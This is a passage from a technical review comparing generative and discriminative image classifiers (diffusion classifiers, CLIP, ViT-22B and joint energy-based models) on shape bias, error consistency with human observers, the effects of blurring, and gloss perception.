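The bound prescribes a particular set of weights, but others often give higher accuracy. Clark and Jaini compared several on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of about 100 kinds of object. Imagen labelled 62.0% correctly with the weights from the bound, 56.1% with the weights used in its training and 68.9% with a simple hand-made formula. Stable Diffusion's accuracy varied much less, from 71.4% to 73.0% across the same three choices.

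Clark and Jaini chose their weighting formula, exp(−7t), by fitting weights to labelled CIFAR-100 images and looking for a simple function with a similar shape. They then used it for all their other datasets. One small part of the classifier was therefore chosen for its classification accuracy, although they point out that weights which fall steadily with noise still correspond to a likelihood bound for data with simple alterations added.

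Li and colleagues weighted all noise levels equally, but they measured the error in predicting the added noise rather than the image. Equal weights on the noise error are equivalent to Imagen's training weights on the image error. For a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, these weights gave 77.5% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the exact bound. Clark and Jaini found the opposite order for Imagen, so the best weights evidently depend on the model.

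Some noise levels are more informative about the label than others. With very little noise, the model can restore the missing detail from the surrounding pixels whatever the prompt is. With very heavy noise, little of the photograph is left, so the model relies mostly on the prompt. When Li and colleagues classified photographs of pets using one noise level at a time, accuracy peaked about halfway between the two extremes.

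For newer models, the range of useful noise levels can be narrow. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3 on images generated by Stable Diffusion 2. In some of these tests, accuracy was zero at more than half of the noise levels. The newer model is better at drawing complex scenes but was worse at classifying them, averaging 39% accuracy across ten benchmarks compared with 43% for earlier versions. Refitting the weights given to the noise levels, using a small share of the labelled data, removed much of the problem. In one test of matching attributes to objects, accuracy rose from 63% to 98%. A diffusion classifier's poor score may therefore be due more to badly chosen weights than to something the model lacks.

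### Why every label adds to the cost

A discriminative network takes in an image and returns the probabilities of all its labels at once. A diffusion classifier takes the label as part of its input, so its network has to run many times for each label, at different noise levels. With 250 noise samples per label, classifying one photograph into ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes 250,000 runs.

To reduce computation, both groups reused the same noisy images for every label, because the error varies greatly between noise patterns while the difference in error between two prompts is much steadier. For Imagen on CIFAR-100, this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of roughly 100. Both groups also dropped labels that were clearly scoring worse than the others, which reduced computation by another factor of eight to ten in Clark and Jaini's version. Li and colleagues' classifier still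 took 18 seconds to label a pet's breed and about 1,000 seconds to label an ImageNet photograph.

Parti, another Google text-to-image model, is cheaper because it isn't a diffusion model. It converts an image into a sequence of tokens, much as a language model does with text, and predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\log p(x|y) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},y)$$

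When Parti scores an existing image, all its tokens are already known, so the network can compute every term of the likelihood in a single pass for each label. This gives the exact likelihood of the token sequence, with no noise to average over.

### Results on the model-vs-human benchmark

Jaini and colleagues ran Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti on all 17 datasets of the model-vs-human benchmark, always with the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the label. They compared these models with 52 discriminative models trained on ImageNet and with two much larger systems, ViT-22B and CLIP. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on 4 billion images. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and it classifies an image by choosing the label whose prompt matches it best.

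| | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP, 1 prompt | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| People | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |

All three generative classifiers have a shape bias within or very near the 92% to 99% range of individual people. Imagen also recognized most of the shapes, which a high shape bias doesn't guarantee. In Clark and Jaini's earlier test on images with conflicting cues, Imagen named the shape in 84.4% of images, Stable Diffusion in 72.5%, ViT-22B in 68.7% and CLIP in 51.6%.

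Generative training has much less of an advantage in the other two columns. ViT-22B has the highest accuracy in the table, and Parti is barely more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Only Imagen leads on error consistency. Stable Diffusion is level with ViT-22B and slightly behind CLIP with 80 prompts, and Parti is behind both. Jaini and colleagues list state-of-the-art agreement with human errors among the properties of generative classifiers, but only Imagen shows it on this benchmark.

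Imagen's lead in error consistency is also small, at 0.03 over the best version of ViT-22B, a discriminative model. The versions of ViT-22B fine-tuned on images of 224, 384 and 560 pixels scored 0.197, 0.258 and 0.281, a range of 0.084, which is three times Imagen's lead. Given how noisy Klein and colleagues found this measure to be, such a small lead is weak evidence about the training objective. The two kinds of model separate more clearly on the images with conflicting cues alone, where the generative classifiers' errors cluster with those of people and the discriminative models' errors cluster with one another.

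### Rotated images and images without coarse structure

On most of the distorted photographs, the generative classifiers lost accuracy at about the same rate as people, but all three did considerably worse than people on rotated ones. They also often failed to draw rotated objects on request, such as an upside-down dog. This fits how a generative classifier works, because a model that gives a low probability to any image of an upside-down dog has little basis for choosing "dog" over "chair" when shown one.

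High-pass filtering, which keeps edges and fine detail but removes the coarse pattern of light and dark, hurt Imagen's performance badly and affected Stable Diffusion and Parti less. Jaini and colleagues suspect the cause is the weights, which may suit Imagen's pixels less well than Stable Diffusion's compressed images. Imagen also receives its images at only 64 × 64 pixels, compared with 512 × 512 for Stable Diffusion and 256 × 256 for Parti, which removes much of the fine detail before classification starts.

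Imagen generates a small image and then enlarges it with two further networks. Clark and Jaini had to work at low resolution because they found that the enlarging networks made poor classifiers. These networks receive the small image as a guide, so the prompt hardly affects what they produce. The first reached only 16.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.7% for the 64 × 64 model.

### Visual illusions

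Jaini and colleagues also tested the models on four pictures that people can see in more than one way, or in which people see a face that isn't there. The pictures included the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, a face in a rock and a portrait made of vegetables. The models redrew the duck-rabbit as a rabbit facing right when the prompt was "an image of a rabbit", and as a duck facing left when the prompt said "duck" instead. They drew the animals and faces where people see them and in the same pose, which the researchers take as evidence that the models understand these illusions.

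The test is suggestive, but it has no score and no comparison with prompts that don't fit the picture. The prompt also supplies the interpretation that a person would have to find unaided. The test can show that a model prompted with a rabbit uses the same parts of the drawing for its ears and face as people do, but not whether the model would detect a rabbit without that prompt or whether it treats the drawing as ambiguous.

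Passing the illusion test doesn't guarantee that a model can classify images. Jaini and colleagues used Muse in place of Parti, a related Google model that can't edit existing pictures. Muse passed the test, but as a classifier it performed at about chance level, even on undistorted photographs. When it couldn't produce a convincing picture for a label, it returned something close to the original image, so the wrong label had a very small error and was chosen. The researchers think a different way of extracting labels might work better.

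### Testing noise as the cause

Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise explained the high shape bias. Noise hides fine texture more than it hides large shapes, so a network that learns from noisy images might come to rely on shape. In line with this, models that did better on blurred photographs tended to have a higher shape bias (r = 0.59).

They tested the idea by training an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise used to train diffusion models. The network still learned to predict labels, so its objective was discriminative. Because noise makes the task harder, they trained it for 300 passes through the data instead of the usual 90.

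| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Noise in training only | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Adding noise in both phases brought the network's shape bias most of the way to that of the generative classifiers, and Jaini and colleagues conclude that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor. But it also lowered the network's accuracy and its agreement with human errors, the other two measures of human-likeness. Adding noise only in training did better, raising shape bias by less but slightly improving the other two scores.

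The rise in shape bias came without a generative objective, as it did in the earlier training on repainted photographs. Diffusion noise isn't necessary for a high shape bias either, since Parti reached 92% without it. Shrinking the images may also contribute to Imagen's shape bias, because it too removes fine texture. Wolff and colleagues attribute Imagen's human-like scores to that step.

Noise can raise shape bias even without training. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, added noise to the test images for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its shape bias rose from 59% to as much as 89.5%, though its accuracy fell somewhat. The model hadn't changed, so the rise must have come from the noise damaging the images' texture.

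### Other differences between the models

Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that their models differ in size, architecture, input resolution, training data, length of training and text encoder (the part that turns prompts into numbers), and that no single factor can be credited with the results. Some of these differences have large effects by themselves. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of about 60% for a CLIP model built on a vision transformer and about 20% for one built on a ResNet-50, although both learn by matching images to captions. A similar transformer-based CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels scored 32%.

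Li and colleagues removed the difference in training data by using a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. It labelled 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, within the range of discriminative networks trained on the same data. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, it reached 30.2%, while the best of those networks reached 20.8%. It showed no advantage on two other sets of unfamiliar photographs. Li and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A may be easier for a generative classifier because its creators used a discriminative network to select the images.

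Stable Diffusion 2 uses the text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, so comparing these two models also holds the text encoder constant. Li and colleagues compared them on Winoground, where a model must match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some grass in a mug" and "a mug in some grass". Stable Diffusion got 38.5% right and OpenCLIP got 33.0%. Chance is 25%, and people get 89.5%. On a wider range of such tests, Jeong and colleagues found that diffusion classifiers did well on the positions of objects, but CLIP usually did better at recognising and counting them.

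*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared diffusion classifiers with OpenCLIP, using the same text encoder for both. The diffusion classifiers were better at assigning attributes to the right objects, but they relied substantially more on the background and on shortcuts involving object size.

Clark and Jaini had seen something similar in computer-drawn scenes with two objects. When both prompts described both objects, but one swapped their colours, Imagen chose correctly 100% of the time, Stable Diffusion 85% and CLIP 54%, which is close to guessing. When each prompt named only one object, such as "a yellow sphere" or "a gray sphere", Imagen's accuracy fell to about 70%. It often chose the colour of the larger object, whatever its shape. Clark and Jaini suggest that under heavy noise, a prompt that names the colour of a large area reduces the denoising error even when it gives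 that colour to the wrong object. If so, a large background would also affect the error more than a small animal. Testing whether this makes generative classifiers more prone to spurious features than discriminative ones would require training both on the same misleading data.

### How prompts change shape bias

The generative classifiers and CLIP were also given different prompts, which complicates the comparison. CLIP's usual method averages 80 prompts per label, which gave a shape bias of 57%. With the single "bad photo" prompt that the generative classifiers used, CLIP's shape bias rose to 80%, which cuts the generative classifiers' lead from 35 to 42 percentage points down to 12 to 19. CLIP's accuracy also fell from 0.71 to 0.55, so the higher shape bias doesn't mean that it recognised shapes better.

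The number of prompts probably didn't cause the rise. Gavrikov and colleagues found a shape bias of 61% for CLIP with 80 prompts and 60% with the single prompt "a photo of a" plus the label. The rise may have come from the word "bad" or from some other difference in how the two groups ran the test.

Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which combine an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a language model that answers questions. They showed these models the images with conflicting cues and asked which of 16 options best described each one. Most scored between 53% and 74%, well above a ResNet-50's 22% but well below people. Several scored significantly higher or lower than their own image encoders, so the language model affects which cue determines the answer.

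They then changed only the instruction, asking for the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the image. They also had a second language model repeatedly write new instructions, using the resulting scores as feedback. These methods moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, to as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Its shape bias with a neutral question was 68%, so the instructions shifted it further toward texture than toward shape. The search used the same images as the final test, so these extremes may not carry over to other images.

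The shape-bias scores of both people and vision-language models depend partly on the instructions they are given. In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, observers gave shape answers 96% of the time under neutral instructions, and still did so about 70% of the time when told to ignore shape and name the texture.

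## Blurring the input of a discriminative model

Imagen shrinks every photograph to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it. Wolff and colleagues suspected that this step, rather than the generative objective, made its answers so human-like. They tested this by giving a discriminative model photographs shrunk in the same way.

Shrinking an image removes fine detail. Any image is a sum of striped patterns, and the *spatial frequency* of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel, so an image 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 cycles, and one 64 pixels wide only 32. Shrinking is therefore a *low-pass filter*, an operation that removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, does much the same but more gradually. If the blur has a width of σ pixels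 and the image is w pixels wide, a pattern of k cycles keeps this share of its contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2(k/w)^2}$$

With σ = 2.5 and w = 224, a pattern of 17 cycles keeps about half its contrast and a pattern of 32 cycles keeps 8%.

The discriminative model was ViT-H-14, a large version of OpenCLIP. Wolff and colleagues either shrank the benchmark's images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again, or blurred them. Without retraining the network, they compared its answers with those of people who had seen the sharp originals.

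| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, sharp images | 0.28 | 60% | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred (σ = 2.5) | 0.37 | 96% | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 0.73 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 0.72 |

At Imagen's resolution, OpenCLIP scores higher than Imagen on error consistency and accuracy, and lower only on shape bias. Blurring the input halves the gap in error consistency that remained between Imagen and people.

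Blurring raised shape bias and error consistency for almost every model that Wolff and colleagues tried, and OpenCLIP's gains in error consistency appeared across the benchmark's distortions. A ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% through blurring alone, slightly above the 78% of the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained and tested with diffusion noise. Shape bias always increased with more blur, but error consistency usually peaked and then fell. Removing the coarse structure instead of the fine detail lowered accuracy sharply and gave low error consistency.

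### The learned filter and human contrast sensitivity

A blur of 2.5 pixels scored best, but some other kind of filter might do better. To find out, Wolff and colleagues used an optimiser to set how much of each frequency to keep. They first calculated, for each image, whether a model should answer correctly or incorrectly to agree best with the human observers. They then adjusted the filter to produce those results. Where the model was supposed to be wrong, they pushed it towards the wrong label to which it already assigned the highest probability.

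The filter had 12,544 adjustable values, more than the number of images in the benchmark, so Wolff and colleagues smoothed it and penalised large values to limit overfitting. The fitted filter keeps mostly low frequencies, and the images it produces look the same as blurred ones. Its score of 0.38 is probably a little too high, because they fitted and tested it on the same images.

Better evidence comes from a filter that nobody fitted to the benchmark. *Contrast sensitivity* is the inverse of the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a striped pattern. Given plenty of time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, but with brief exposures they are most sensitive to wider ones. Wolff and colleagues adapted Donald Kelly's 1979 formula for this sensitivity to the benchmark's 200-millisecond exposures and to images that span three degrees of the visual field. The Gaussian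 blur that best matched the resulting curve had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur with the highest error consistency. Using the curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365.

Wolff and colleagues conclude that filtering works because it gives the network roughly the image that reaches a person's visual cortex in a fifth of a second. If they are right, a different filter should work best for longer exposures. They didn't test this, partly because people given more time make fewer errors and move their eyes.

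Other research fits this account less well. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova, Majaj and colleagues (2023) added noise to one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measured how much it hurt recognition. Networks relied on a band two to four times as wide as the human one. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) put the human band at 28 to 56 cycles per image. By the formula above, the best blur leaves about 15% of the contrast at the bottom of that band and almost none at the top. The filter that makes OpenCLIP's errors most human-like thus removes most of the detail that people seem to rely on.

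The two findings may be compatible, since contrast sensitivity is measured with patterns that are only just visible. People can still see high-contrast fine patterns at frequencies where their sensitivity is low, whereas the blur weakens faint and high-contrast patterns by the same proportion. If this explains the difference, the blur only roughly imitates what the eye passes on.

### Why a more accurate model agrees less with people

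Blurring cost OpenCLIP six percentage points of accuracy, and some loss of this kind is necessary for a very high error consistency. Wolff and colleagues rewrite κ in a form that makes the reason easier to see:

$$\kappa = \frac{2(r-pq)}{p+q-2pq}$$

Here p is the model's accuracy, q is the person's, and r is the share of images that both get right. If the model is the more accurate of the two, the best it can do is to be right wherever the person is, which makes r equal to q. For a person who gets 72% right, the highest possible values are:

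| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 72% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.44 |
| 95% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 |

Each additional image the model gets right is one the person got wrong, so it counts as a disagreement. A model with 90% accuracy could get right every image the person did and still agree with them only about as well as two people agree with each other.

Wolff and colleagues also calculated that the highest average error consistency (κ) any set of answers could reach against the benchmark's actual observers is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. Nothing can reach 1, because the observers made different errors and a single set of answers can't match them all. But a model can beat the human average of 0.43 by failing only on images that most people get wrong, without copying individual people's slips. The highest possible error consistency falls steadily as accuracy rises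 above 0.67.

The main result is open to doubt because blurring brought OpenCLIP's accuracy down to exactly the human average. Its errors might have become more human-like only because it now made about as many as humans do. But matching average human accuracy is not enough to make a model's errors human-like. In the tests by Jaini and colleagues, the original CLIP model with 80 prompts had an accuracy of 0.71 on sharp images but an error consistency of only 0.28. Blurring may still bring OpenCLIP's accuracy closer to that of humans on each separate distortion, which an overall average can't show.

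### How precise the scores are

Klein and colleagues interpret these scores by imagining that one observer copies another's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals the share copied. Blurred OpenCLIP is as accurate as the average person, so its score of 0.37 corresponds roughly to copying on 37% of images. The figure for two people is 43%.

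Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. They draw images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. For the benchmark's 52 original models, the bootstrapped rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the published ranking, so the broad order is fairly stable, though neighbouring models can swap places. On Brain-Score, a leaderboard that compares networks with the brain and with human behaviour, any of the models ranked second to tenth could have been the true second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, but each condition of the model-vs-human benchmark has 160 to 640 images.

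By this standard, the scores of 0.35, 0.365, 0.37 and 0.38 are too close to show which filter is best. But the rise from 0.28 to 0.37 is three times Imagen's lead over the best version of ViT-22B, and it is unlikely to be due to chance because most of the other networks made similar gains.

### What resizing leaves unexplained

Stable Diffusion classified the same images at 512 × 512 pixels and Parti at 256 × 256. Both resolutions are higher than CLIP's 224 × 224, so shrinking the images can't explain the two models' shape biases of 93% and 92%. Neither model beat the best discriminative models on error consistency, so there is less to explain about their errors.

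Other parts of these systems might remove texture without shrinking the image. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the images diffusion models restored during classification usually had no texture left, so denoising itself could filter it out. That might explain Stable Diffusion's results but not those of Parti, which doesn't denoise.

The evidence is indirect even for Imagen. Wolff and colleagues changed the input to OpenCLIP and other discriminative networks, but not to Imagen, whose 64 × 64 model can't use a sharper image. They showed that a discriminative model can match or exceed most of Imagen's scores when its input has equally little detail. This removes the main reason for crediting the generative objective, but it doesn't prove that shrinking the images caused Imagen's scores. Wolff and colleagues write that the resizing "largely" explains the improved alignment of generative models.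 Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, say more cautiously that filtering can "partly" reproduce the apparent advantages, which fits the results for Stable Diffusion and Parti better.

### A human-like concept or a human-like input

Blurring didn't change OpenCLIP's weights, so what the network had learned about cats was the same when it scored 0.28 as when it scored 0.37. It may already have been able to recognise coarse shapes but relied more on fine detail when the image was sharp. Or blurring may only make the same images hard for the network as for people, while the network still uses different features.

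Its accuracy of 0.72 on blurred images somewhat supports the first possibility, since a network that knew only fine textures would have done far worse. The rise in shape bias is less informative because removing texture can raise that score by itself. Even the human score may depend partly on how visible the textures are. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the standard images with conflicting cues, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

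A better test would be one that a network can't pass just by ignoring texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, using pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures, and guessing among the nine categories would get both right less than 2% of the time.

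Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, including some trained with three methods known to raise shape bias, such as training on repainted photographs. These methods had little or no effect on the anagram score. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 24%, while one of the same size trained to match images with text scored 78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. The best networks came close to people's scores and had learned either from captions or from images without labels. Doshi and colleagues did not test blurring, but their results show that a network can gain shape bias without getting better at recognising how an object's parts fit together.

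### Training on a developmental visual diet

A filter applied during training, unlike one applied only at test time, can change what the network learns. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that imitate human eyesight from birth to the age of 25. The images begin blurred, grey and low in detail and gradually become normal. To imitate a baby's poor contrast sensitivity, they split each image into its frequencies and deleted those too weak for a child of the simulated age to detect. The networks were trained to label the images, so the objective remained discriminative, and all the test images were sharp.

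A mild version of the diet raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs from 34% to 70%, and its accuracy from 63% to 65%. A strong version raised the shape bias to 90%, and an intermediate one raised it to 83% but lowered accuracy by about four points. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the stages, the network made fewer choices based on shape. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, which trained networks on unlabelled videos that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, also found more robust object recognition.

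Blur was a minor factor in training. Training with only the changes in sharpness gave a shape bias of 41%, while training with only the changes in contrast sensitivity gave 73%. At test time, by contrast, blur alone raised OpenCLIP's shape bias to 96%. Wolff and colleagues suggest that training on blurred images may make a network less susceptible to blur and so change which errors it makes. They note that earlier blur-trained networks had slightly higher error consistency than standard ones, but still well below 0.2.

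The diet also helped on a test that involves more than texture. Each picture shows a scene, such as a forest or a market, whose elements form a hidden shape, such as a cat. The network trained on the strong diet named the hidden shape in 36% of the pictures, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on repainted photographs. This suggests that the diet changed which features the network uses.

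Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to adversarial examples, with accuracy under one strong attack rising from 11% to 39%. But that attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a thirtieth of the commonly used limit of 8/255.

Experiments by Shao and colleagues give reason to doubt that favouring the right frequencies is enough to make a network see as people do. They first studied networks trained both to label images and to match brain scans of people looking at pictures. The networks that relied more on the human frequency band also resisted adversarial attacks better, with a rank correlation of 0.98. They then trained new networks to favour particular frequencies directly, by scrambling all the others in 30% or 50% of the training images.

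Favouring the human band made the networks easier to attack. Favouring coarser detail sometimes helped a little, but training on brain scans helped much more, despite changing the networks' use of frequencies far less. Most of the new networks had internal representations no closer to human brain activity than those of an ordinary network. Shao and colleagues suggest that this kind of training teaches a network which frequencies to use, but not what information to extract from them.

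## One network trained between the two objectives

The large models compared so far differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the objective. That would require training one network on one set of images and changing only the weight given to each objective. The *joint energy-based model* (JEM) makes this possible and needs only the parts of an ordinary classifier. A JEM also scored highest in Golan and colleagues' test with controversial CIFAR-10 images.

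### A density inside an ordinary classifier

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per label, called a logit. If f(x)[y] is the logit of label y for the input x, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)[y']}}$$

Only the differences between the logits matter here. If "cat" gets 2 and "dog" gets 0, the probability of "cat" is 88%, and it is still 88% if they get 7 and 5. An ordinary classifier therefore makes no use of the overall height of its logits. Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed using that height to express how probable the image itself is:

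$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_{y} e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}$$

In the example, the sum in the formula for p(x) is 8.4 for the first pair of logits and about 1,245 for the second. The model therefore treats the second image as 148 times as probable as the first, although it gives both the same probability of showing a cat. Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) gives the softmax formula again, so the same logits define both the classifier and the density.

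Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean adding up the sum for every possible image, which isn't feasible, but Z is the same for every image and cancels out of any comparison between two of them. The name "energy-based" comes from physics, where states of low energy are the probable ones. The energy of an image is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}$$

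### Sampling by noisy gradient steps

A JEM learns by maximising log p(x,y), which equals log p(y|x) + log p(x). Ordinary classifiers also maximise the classification term, log p(y|x). The image term, log p(x), is harder to maximise. Training must lower the energy of the training images and raise the energy of images to which the model assigns too much probability, which are found by drawing samples from the model. If training only lowered the energy of the training images, the network could do so by lowering the energy of every image equally, which would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

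The sampler starts from some image and repeatedly changes its pixels:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_x E(x_t) + \omega, \qquad \omega \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\eta I)$$

The gradient step, whose size is set by η, moves the image towards lower energy. The random noise ω keeps the sampler from settling at the nearest low point, so it also visits less probable images. In practice the sampler runs for about 20 steps, and a buffer stores the results so later runs can continue from them. Each training step then lowers the energy of some real images and raises the energy of the sampled ones. Once the samples resemble the real images, the two changes roughly cancel.

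Training of this kind often breaks down. According to *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023), Grathwohl and colleagues themselves named instability as the method's most significant flaw. Later work has made training more stable and reduced the computation it requires, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) recounts, but mostly keeps the sampling loop.

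### One weight from 0 to 1

Chang Ortega and colleagues used JEMs to vary the objective while keeping the architecture and data fixed. They trained eleven networks for each set of training data, with a mixing weight α that rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \cdot \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_D\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_G\|}\cdot \mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

Here L_D is the average of log p(y|x) and L_G the average of log p(x). At α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and at α = 1 it learns only the density of the images. The fraction rescales the image term so that both terms push on the network's weights about equally. Without it, a network with α = 0.1 would get about 92% of its push from the image term if that term's gradient were 100 times as large as the classification term's.

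The comparison is well controlled, though not perfectly. The ImageNet networks worked on images compressed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, so even the purely discriminative network (α = 0) received its input from a component trained to reconstruct images. But all eleven networks shared that component, and an ordinary classifier trained directly on pixels was about as accurate as the α = 0 network. The networks with high α also trained for longer because they converged more slowly.

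Chang Ortega and colleagues compared the networks with people on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What people did | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic regions (ClickMe) | Marked the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object | 0.3 |
| Gloss | Rated how shiny rendered surfaces looked | 0.5 |
| Distorted photographs (model-vs-human) | Named the object | 0.5–0.6 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | Named the object | 0.5–0.6 |
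| Perceptual similarity (BAPPS) | Judged which of two distorted patches looked more like the original, and whether a distortion was visible | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty (CIFAR-10H) | Labelled small photographs, about 51 people per image | 0.8 |

On perceptual similarity, the network with α = 0.6 scored 57.5% at predicting which distortions people could see, just below the 58.4% that the best discriminative network from earlier research scored. It also had the highest score for choosing the more similar patch, a task where people's consistency limits scores to 83%.

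The researchers calculated which parts of each photograph most affected the network and compared the resulting map with the regions people had marked as diagnostic. The maps were diffuse and fragmented at α = 0, concentrated on the object at 0.3, and less focused again at higher values.

The uncertainty benchmark measures whether a network is unsure about the same images as people are. The score is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_human log p_model, and lower is better. If 80% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 20% call it a dog, a network that gives those labels probabilities of 80% and 20% scores 0.50, while one that gives them 99% and 1% scores 0.93, although both choose "cat". On the whole set, two separate groups of people score 0.55 against each other. The network with α = 0.8 came closest to human uncertainty without any training on it. Some of its advantage could come just from making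 less extreme predictions. A discriminative network can also learn to do this, but the comparison doesn't include one adjusted that way.

Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest why the best weights differ. Finding diagnostic regions means picking out what separates one category from another, which suits a mostly discriminative network. Human uncertainty may depend more on how unusual an image is, which p(x) measures. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it.

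### The case of gloss

Gloss is hard to judge because the highlights on a surface depend on its shape and lighting as well as its material. People make consistent mistakes about it. For example, they usually see a bumpy surface as shinier than a flatter one made of the same material. A model of human vision should make the same mistakes.

Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, tested whether such mistakes could arise from learning the structure of images without labels. They rendered 10,000 pictures of bumpy surfaces that were either glossy or matte, in various colours and under six kinds of lighting. A generative network called a PixelVAE learned to compress each picture into ten numbers and to predict its pixels one at a time from those numbers and the preceding pixels. A supervised network, a ResNet that also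 had a layer of ten numbers, learned to label the same pictures as glossy or matte. They trained ten copies of each network.

To get gloss ratings from either network, they found the boundary that best separated glossy from matte pictures within its ten numbers. How far a new picture fell on the glossy side of that boundary served as the network's rating. Both networks separated the two kinds of surface more than 99% of the time, so they differed very little in accuracy. They differed greatly in how well they predicted people:

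| | Gloss ratings of 50 new surfaces (R²) | Misjudgements as relief increased (median R²) |
|---|---|---|
| PixelVAE | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Supervised ResNet | 0.40 | −1.45 |
| True reflectance | 0.73 | – |

R² is the share of the variation in human answers that a prediction accounts for. The PixelVAE predicted the ratings of 20 observers better than the surfaces' true reflectance did.

The misjudgement test used 20 sequences of seven pictures in which the material stayed the same and the bumps grew deeper. Someone who judged the material correctly would rate all seven pictures equally glossy. People's ratings usually rose with the depth of the bumps, and in seven sequences they peaked in the middle. In 18 of the 20 sequences, the PixelVAE correctly predicted which of these patterns would occur. The supervised network's negative R² means its predictions fit people's ratings worse than a flat line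 at the human average, and for most sequences they ran in the opposite direction to the ratings. Storrs and colleagues had chosen sequences on which the two networks disagreed, much as Golan and colleagues did with controversial stimuli, so the size of the gap between the networks applies to those sequences and not to surfaces in general.

The networks' internal representations suggest a reason for the difference. The PixelVAE's ten numbers also captured lighting and the depth of the bumps, but did not separate them completely from gloss. If human vision learns in a similar way, shape and lighting would affect its judgements of gloss too. Supervised training did less to make the network represent anything besides gloss. The unsupervised network's advantage also held across changes to the networks' depth and training settings. Of 14 further unsupervised networks, 11 beat all 14 further supervised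 ones, and the other three had failed to train.

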